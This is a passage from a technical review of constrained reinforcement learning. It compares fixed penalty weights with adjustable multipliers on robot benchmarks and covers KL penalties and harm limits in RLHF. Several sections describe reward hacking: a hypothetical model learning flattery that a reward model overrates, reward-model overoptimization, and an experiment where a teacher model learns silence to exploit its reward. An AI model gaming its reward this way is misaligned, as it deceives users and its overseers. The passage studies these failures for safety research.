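The CRAX benchmark is more neutral, since Tomilin and colleagues were not promoting an algorithm of their own. They ran the whole simulation on graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks. This speed let them train for 500 million steps per run, use ten seeds, and search over the settings of every method. The eight tasks include familiar ones, such as driving to a goal among hazards, and new ones, such as controlling a spider-like robot that has to keep some of its legs off the ground.

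They tested seven constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, FOCOPS and a fixed penalty, again with a limit of 25. None was best across the tasks, so a designer can't rely on a general ranking and has to try several methods on the task at hand. Learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

### Fixed penalties on the Ant's circle task

The 2017 CPO paper contains an early direct comparison with fixed penalties. Achiam and colleagues trained the four-legged Ant to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip. For the fixed-penalty runs, they used TRPO and subtracted the cost, weighted by 1, 5 or 50, from the reward. The cost included the same safety margin that CPO used.

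With a penalty weight of 1, the Ant pursued the reward and incurred very high costs, while a weight of 5 kept the cost down but the Ant never learned to earn reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without anyone choosing a weight.

A fivefold change in the weight turned one kind of failure into the other, so the outcome can be sensitive to the weight chosen. The result doesn't show that every fixed weight fails, because Achiam and colleagues tried nothing between 1 and 5, and a weight of 2 or 3 might have produced a robot that ran within the limit.

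The failure at a weight of 5 also has two possible causes. Standing still may have been the best policy at that weight, or a better policy may have existed but the penalty discouraged the Ant from moving before it had learned to run. An untrained Ant that stumbles out of the safe strip incurs the penalty long before it earns much reward. With the multiplier method, the penalty was low early on, and the Ant did learn to run.

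Tessler and colleagues similarly argue that returns grow during training, so a penalty that suits the finished policy can overwhelm the reward at the start and trap the agent in a poor policy. If they are right, an adjustable multiplier helps partly through its timing, and a fixed weight could fail even if it equals the final multiplier. Training a new policy with the weight fixed at that value would test this, but neither paper reports doing so. A penalty that rises on a preset schedule would be another useful comparison, because it changes during training without responding to the measured cost.

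### The motor-torque experiment

Tessler and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2018. They wanted to make robots' motors last longer by keeping average torque below 25%. They trained six simulated robots with PPO for a million steps each, using either their adjustable multiplier or one of four fixed weights. Each cell shows the average torque, then the reward.

| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adjustable multiplier |
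|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94 | 37.4% / 65 | 32.8% / 17 | 2.4% / 12 | 24.0% / 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% / 3,364 | 28.4% / 3,199 | 13.6% / 824 | 17.8% / 266 | 25.2% / 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% / 2,611 | 31.4% / 1,768 | 15.7% / 866 | 14.3% / 329 | 26.0% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% / 617 | 28.1% / 617 | 28.5% / 1,152 | 30.5% / 119 | 24.3% / 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% / 2,990 | 40.8% / 2,462 | 13.9% / 0 | 13.9% / −2 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
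| Ant | 36.7% / 1,313 | 35.9% / 1,234 | 16.6% / 1,012 | 16.7% / 957 | 15.2% / 1,032 |

Tessler and colleagues conclude that their method found a policy that met or nearly met the limit for every robot. They also say it outperformed the fixed penalty weights that met the limit, except on Walker2d, and call the result on Hopper unclear.

The best evidence that the multiplier beats fixed weights comes from three robots. On Humanoid, only the multiplier met the limit. On Swimmer, it earned six times as much reward as the only fixed weight that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, the multiplier earned a reward of 1,547 and missed the limit by 1.7 percentage points, while the fixed weights either missed it by more than 12 points or earned no reward.

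The multiplier does less well on a strict reading. It exceeded the limit on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, so under Ray and colleagues' rule, any fixed weight that met the limit would beat it on all three. On Ant, it beat a weight of 0.1 by only 2%. It also used 15.2% torque there when the limit allowed 25%, although the Ant without any penalty earned 1,313, so the penalty was evidently stronger than the limit required.

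The adjustable method failed most clearly on Walker2d. Without a penalty, the robot earned a reward of 3,364 and used 24.6% torque, already under the 25% limit. The correct multiplier was therefore zero, and the adjustable method should have matched that reward. It earned 592, less than the 824 that a fixed weight of 0.1 earned within the limit. Since the multiplier started at zero, torque must have exceeded 25% at some point in training. The resulting penalty may then have made the robot learn a poor way of walking that it never abandoned.

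However, the results are noisy, as the runs with a weight of 0.00001 show. If torque counts as a share of its maximum, this weight subtracts at most 0.00001 from the reward at each step, so the results should be almost the same as with no penalty. Yet Swimmer's torque rose from 30.4% to 37.4%, Walker2d's rose from 24.6% to 28.4%, and Hopper's reward fell by a third. The multiplier's results on five of the six robots are within 2 points of the limit, so another set of runs could have put several of them on the other side. The same is true of Walker2d without a penalty, which met the limit by only 0.4 points.

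The weights tested, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, were also very far apart. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, raising the weight from 0.00001 to 0.1 cut torque from above 31% to below 17%, so a weight in between would probably have brought it close to 25%. The experiment shows that one weight chosen without tuning doesn't work for every robot, but it doesn't compare an adjustable multiplier with a well-chosen weight.

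### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should use the same cost signal, underlying learning algorithm and number of training steps per run. They should also get the same total computation, including the runs used to choose settings. A fixed penalty needs a weight, a multiplier needs a learning rate and a starting value, and a PID controller needs three gains.

Ramirez and colleagues count one training run for a constrained method, but one run is enough only if its settings work the first time. If tuning the multiplier takes six runs, the fixed penalty should get six runs as well. If the right weight lies somewhere between 0.01 and 100, and the cost falls steadily as the weight rises, a designer can halve the range on a logarithmic scale after each run. After six runs, the top of the range is only about 15% above the bottom. Noise makes real searches less precise, but this is still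 a far stronger baseline than a few weights spaced a factor of a thousand apart.

A constrained method may still be better than fixed penalties if its settings carry over from one task to the next, because the designer then has to tune them only once. The designer could test this by tuning both methods on one group of robots and comparing them on another. The designer should also choose the settings on one set of seeds and report results on a different set. Otherwise, the method with more settings has more chances to score well by luck.

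If the robot learns in the real world, the comparison should also include the harm done while searching for a penalty weight. A run of 10 million steps at a cost rate of 0.025 has 250,000 unsafe steps, so trying seven weights could lead to 1.75 million. In a simulator, only the computing time of the search matters.

### Fixed penalties in recent studies

Many studies of new algorithms don't compare them against a fixed penalty. *CSPO* (2026) compares its method with eleven others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, none of which simply subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. The cone-constrained study and Hazra and colleagues also omit this comparison. These studies can show which constrained method does best on their tasks, but not whether a designer needs a constrained method instead of a fixed penalty.

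*Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) has one of the more careful designs. Its vehicles learn to share radio channels within several cost budgets. The fixed-penalty version has the same observations, neural networks, costs and amount of stored experience as the version with adjustable weights, so the two differ only in how the constraints enter learning. However, the search for the five fixed weights covered only four combinations, each run for 250 episodes on a single seed. The fixed penalty also applies only to cost above the budget, so this baseline already uses the limit, unlike an ordinary fixed penalty.

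How much the penalty weight matters seems to depend on the task. A fivefold change was decisive on the Ant's circle task. *MC-CPO* (2026) trains a simulated tutoring system whose reward is student engagement, with separate costs for behaviour that harms learning. It chose two weights for its fixed-penalty baseline in a small pilot search. In its larger experiments, with 25 concepts to teach, varying the penalty's strength a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 5, made no difference.

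The same weight can also have different effects in different algorithms. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests nine weights between 0 and 1 on the cost of entering lava. Its underlying algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and rescales their scores by how much they vary. If two attempts both reach the goal but one touches lava and loses 0.01, rescaling magnifies that 0.01 into the full difference between a good attempt and a bad one. In the experiment, a weight of 0.01 was enough to bring visits to the lava close to their minimum. When the paper's method rescaled each signal separately and applied the weights afterwards, the agent reached the goal more often and the results varied less between seeds. Unless a comparison specifies how scores are rescaled, readers could credit the constraint with an improvement that came from the rescaling.

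Of these studies, CRAX comes closest to a fair comparison. It gives the fixed penalty the same 500 million steps per run as the other methods, tests it on the same tasks with ten seeds, and includes it in the search over settings. No method was best across the tasks, which is much weaker support for constrained training than the experiments of 2017 and 2018 seemed to offer. Equal training runs make total computation equal only if the search over settings is also equally large for every method.

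## Applying the two limits to language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and its policy is the probability it assigns to each possible token. The reward usually arrives only when the reply is complete. The safety limit caps a learned harm score, and the closeness limit keeps the model near a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the model trained to imitate human-written replies.

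### From demonstrations to a reference policy

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has three stages. Developers first produce the reference policy ρ by training a general language model on demonstrations, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. People then compare replies to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy π to score well on the reward model.

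The KL term enters this last stage as a deduction from the reward. For a reply y to a prompt x, the model earns

r(x,y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The average deduction over the model's own replies is β times KL(π‖ρ). The divergence is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. If the model always gives the same reply, and the reference gives that reply once in 100 times, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

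In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave several reasons for deducting the KL term. It keeps the replies varied, and it keeps them similar to the text the reward model was trained on. In their tests on continuing a story in a given style, the KL term was also part of the task, because the human judges rated only style and the term had to keep the text coherent.

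### A fixed weight, a target and a hard limit

The simplest choice is to fix the weight β before training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

A fixed weight doesn't fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β to reach a target:

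e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

This is an adjustable multiplier for a limit on KL divergence, but it changes by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. It can rise by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, enforced a hard limit by building a network whose divergence from the reference over a whole episode cannot exceed a given budget. They had tried a penalty with a fixed weight per token, but it became too small to matter once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the model never learned anything.

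To see the difference, suppose a model can give a plain reply, with a reward of 0, or a flattering one that the reward model overrates. The reference model gives the flattering reply 1% of the time. Under a fixed weight β, the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows how often the best policy gives the flattering reply.

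| Control | Flattery earns 1 | Flattery earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, β = 0.5 | 7% (0.08 nats) | 80% (3.2 nats) |
| Target of 0.5 nats | 22% | up to 99.6%, then 22% |
| Hard limit of 0.5 nats | 22% | 22% |

With the target, β settles at 0.30 while flattery earns a reward of 1. If the model then starts producing a kind of flattery that earns a reward of 3, β has to triple. This takes at least 56 updates, during which the model may flatter almost all the time.

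The delay can also cause problems after the model has moved far from the reference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested PPO with an adjustable KL weight that started at 0.05. The reward began to fall halfway through training because the model had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward.

### Safe RLHF, step by step

A single reward model has to cover both helpfulness and harm, so it hides the trade-off between them. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two and put a limit on harm. Each round of their method has five steps:

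1. Collect prompts and several replies to each. From the second round on, researchers also write prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as *red-teaming*.
2. Ask crowdworkers to mark each reply as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then rank pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
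3. Train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a *cost model* on the harm rankings and the safety labels.
4. Train the language model with PPO to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit.
5. Update the multiplier λ from a moving average of the cost, and continue training.

When someone asks for help with a crime, a complete answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so a worker who must give one overall preference has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they ranked the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

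The safety labels give the cost model a zero point. Its training loss for a pair of replies, where y₁ is the more harmful, is

−ln σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − ln σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − ln σ( s₂C(y₂) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the cost model to rank the pair correctly, and the other two train it to score unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds put 85% to 96% of replies on the correct side of zero.

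Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible reply, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A limit on the average still allows a few very harmful replies.

The method sets a limit on harm but not on distance from the reference, which it penalizes with a fixed weight. The KL weight stays at 0.1 throughout, with half of the penalty going to the reward and half to the cost. The algorithm adds λ times the cost penalty to the reward penalty and divides by 1 + λ, so the effective weight is 0.05 whatever the value of λ. The second round uses the model from the first round as its reference, so a model can stay close to its reference in every round and still end up far from the original.

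The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. Human raters judged 53.08% of its replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, and this fell to 2.45% after three rounds of training. Its helpfulness rating also rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the starting model.

These gains came from the whole procedure, including new prompts and fresh labels in each round. A comparison with fixed mixing, where the reward is R − νC and ν never changes, gives better evidence about the multiplier itself. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of ν and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judge the replies. Values of 0.01 and 0.5 gave too little weight to harmlessness, while 5, 10 and 100 gave too little to helpfulness. Values of 1 and 2 produced a better balance, but the adjustable multiplier still did better.

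This is a much closer search than Tessler and colleagues made with their robots, but a weight of 1.5 or 3 might still have closed the gap. In theory, some fixed weight should match the best constrained policy's value, so an advantage over every fixed weight would have to come from changing the penalty during training. Dai and colleagues similarly attribute the gap to λ falling once the model meets the limit, which lets training concentrate on helpfulness.

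### Constrained RLHF: stopping before a reward misleads

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, used limits for a different problem. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so raising its score improves the replies at first but eventually makes them worse. The paper calls the score at which the replies start to get worse the *proxy point*.

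Their test used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. The evaluation score, used in place of human ratings, averaged several other measures of text quality and variety.

To find the proxy points, they trained models on one reward at a time without a KL penalty. The evaluation score rose and then fell in both cases. They also fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, because the two rewards are correlated. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the separate proxy points, and using that pair as the thresholds worked better.

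They then tried three ways of using the thresholds:

| Variant | What the model maximises | Requirement for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | the weighted rewards | at most the threshold |
| μ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | at least the threshold |
| ξ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | equal to the threshold |

All-PPO, the obvious way to cap a reward, did worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because the objective pushes each reward up while the constraint pushes it down. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual roles by making closeness the objective and the rewards constraints. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can also be negative, which penalises the model for exceeding a threshold. ξ-PPO had the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of μ-PPO, whose intent score kept rising past its threshold.

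Finding the proxy points took ten runs, so to keep the comparison fair, the ordinary PPO baseline was also given ten runs for tuning its fixed weights. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained its performance better than the baseline, whose weights suited only the original length.

The thresholds had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the score level off early, and setting them 10% too high made training disregard closeness and keep increasing the rewards past the point where they were useful. Another version searched for the thresholds within a single run but sometimes stopped at a local optimum. Every version needs occasional access to the true objective, which for a real assistant means paying people to rate replies during training.

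### Harm limits in 2025 and 2026

Safe RLHF has become a standard starting point for new methods, most of which change one part of its design, such as the guarantee, the training algorithm or the kind of limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models as a test.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final examination. They split the prompts into two sets and train on one, with a stricter limit that leaves a margin for sampling error. They then run the finished model on the other set and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

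average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

where m is the number of test replies and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 3 and the limit is 0. With 1,000 test replies, the 95% upper bound is −0.04 and the model passes, but with 500 the bound is 0.02 and it fails. With this test, the chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most about 5%. A developer who keeps changing the settings and retesting on the same prompts loses this guarantee, because one attempt may pass by luck.

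The guarantee also covers only the learned cost. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well, and zero isn't necessarily the boundary between safe and unsafe. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method had a high probability of producing models that were safe according to the learned cost.

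*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* adapts the multiplier to GRPO, the most common critic-free training algorithm for large models. The designer states each limit as a rate, such as at most 1% of attempts breaking a rule. GRPO's rescaling of combined scores could magnify a small cost in the lava test, but it can also weaken one. Suppose the reward and a cost each have a weight of 0.5. The reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 within the group, but the cost's is only 0.1 because violations are rare. If the designer combines them before rescaling and they are uncorrelated, their effective weights are 0.98 and 0.20, so the cost has a fifth of the intended influence relative to the reward. Raising one multiplier also changes the shared standard deviation, which changes the strength of every other constraint.

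Rescaling each signal separately avoids this. It also improved compliance with the limits in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with task performance as good as before or better. However, training no longer exactly follows the original constrained objective, because a rare violation now counts for more than its average cost implies.

Some methods limit rare bad replies instead of the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. The new model should exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference does. This rules out a mixture of many mild replies and a few terrible ones, unless the reference already has it. The requirement would be weak with a reference like Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful replies more than half the time. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training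 with CVaR, which improves the average over the worst share of replies to each prompt.

Researchers also disagree about whether λ should adapt at all. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces it with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit, like the one in Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the multiplier but criticizes Safe RLHF for the computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

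Theorists have also extended these methods beyond single replies. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a continuing conversation as a constrained Markov decision process and proves that its algorithms converge. Such methods learn by trying slightly altered policies, which can cause harm even if the main policy is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training to meet the limits.

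### Robots that follow language

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements, so the safety limit in their training again concerns physical harm. SafeVLA, an early method for these models, uses a multiplier to limit the expected total cost.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this approach because it tends to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. ShieldVLA instead learns to estimate, from images, the region in which the robot can still stay safe. Training maximises the reward inside that region and teaches the robot to recover near the edge. A separate vision-language model scores safety against written criteria, so nobody has to label the cost of each step. On five benchmarks, the method reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

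*VLSA* (2025) objects that training alone sets no explicit boundary while the robot is running, and adds a safety layer much like an action filter.

### Whether KL terms and harm limits are still in use

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty to stay near a base policy. Later work varies in whether it uses one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still includes the penalty in its account of RLHF with PPO, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies it to every token. GRPO's standard objective also has a KL term, but its weight can be set to zero. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot models with a multiplier and GRPO, does this and relies on clipping. Clipping discourages large changes in a single update, but it does not stop the model from drifting far from the reference over thousands of updates.

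Explicit harm limits appear to be less common than fixed weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes fixed, hand-set weights as common practice in training large models. None of these works documents how a leading laboratory trains its current models, so they are weak evidence about commercial systems in 2026.

### Rare replies with extreme scores

A KL term is meant to keep the language model's outputs where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

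Suppose the reference's replies score above t with probability 1/t². A new policy produces such replies with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average score rises by roughly 10 or more, because a fraction 10/t of its replies score at least t. If t is 1,000, the change affects 1% of replies and the divergence is 0.08 nats. If t is a million, it affects one reply in 100,000 and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. The policy can therefore gain a large reward while staying very close to the reference. If the extreme scores are all errors, the replies are on average no better than before.

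A tighter KL limit doesn't remove such policies, because they can be as close to the reference as the limit requires. If the errors are instead light-tailed, such as those that follow a bell curve, and are independent of a reply's true quality, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the errors probably aren't independent of quality in practice.

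The researchers looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02, too little to make exploiting it worthwhile. These models showed little sign of the problem, but future ones may differ. A reward with a maximum value prevents the problem altogether.

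### When the reference is a learned imitator

Cohen and colleagues' objection applies even if the reward has no extreme errors. Developers want the model to stay close to a trusted person, but can only keep it close to a network that imitates that person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because its training data don't rule the action out. The imitator is still good by the usual measure, KL(person‖imitator), which is only 0.01. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

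Reinforcement learning can then seek out these possibilities. The theory concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might explain the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program is "act like this person until some new event happens, then maximise reward". Until the event, it predicts the person's behaviour as well as a program that always imitates them, so earlier data cannot rule it out. If it is 20 bits longer than the always-imitate program, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ times that program's weight. Switching to reward maximisation then adds a total of about 20 × ln 2, or 14 nats, to the KL divergence from the imitator, however long the new behaviour lasts.

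More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Here the reference is suitably uncertain, and the policy exploits that uncertainty. Rudner and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem with robots, where the reference was too confident in unfamiliar states.

An experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference model and the simulated student in a conversation with a teacher. The trained model played the teacher and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a hard limit of 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After the first few silences, the reference model assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the limit.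 With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching to the trained model's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for the trained model to always do something that the original model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't dilute the effect, so a small divergence per token can be misleading. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because silence was a simple behaviour, but being optimal wasn't what made it simple. Cohen and colleagues also say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

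They propose a more cautious reference that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0%, the reference gives it 0%, so no policy within a KL limit can take it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If the set includes the true model of the person, any policy within the KL limit of the reference is also within that limit of the person. The chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model.

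### Distances that penalise rare behaviour more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, change the distance instead of the reference. They compare occupancy measures, here scaled to sum to 1, using the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = average of x(s,a) / x_ref(s,a) over the learner's state-action pairs, minus 1

Making a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain gives a KL divergence of 10 nats but a χ² of about 22,000. χ² also detects the heavy-tailed policy described above, because it stays near 100 as t grows, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. It could still fail to detect such a policy if the tails were heavier, with infinite variance.

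Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores have a correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. If each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ ( measured gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r

Suppose r is 0.6 and the measured gain is 1. If χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least 1. If χ² is 4, the lower bound on the true gain is −1, so the policy may be worse than the reference. Unlike a KL penalty on action choices, this bound gives the designer a condition that guarantees an improvement, provided the correlation is known.

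The table shows the true reward in five tests, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
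| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference. The advantage of comparing occupancy measures is clearest in glucose control, where the measured reward is higher when less is spent on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference's action choices, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The results somewhat overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

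For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of comparison are the same, so the language-model result reflects only the change from KL to χ². The improvement from 16.81 to 16.94 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice of comparison to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools, where early actions affect later states, as they do for the glucose patient. Measuring the distance is also harder for these models, because χ² on occupancy measures needs a discriminator trained alongside the policy, while the KL term can be computed directly from the two models' token probabilities.
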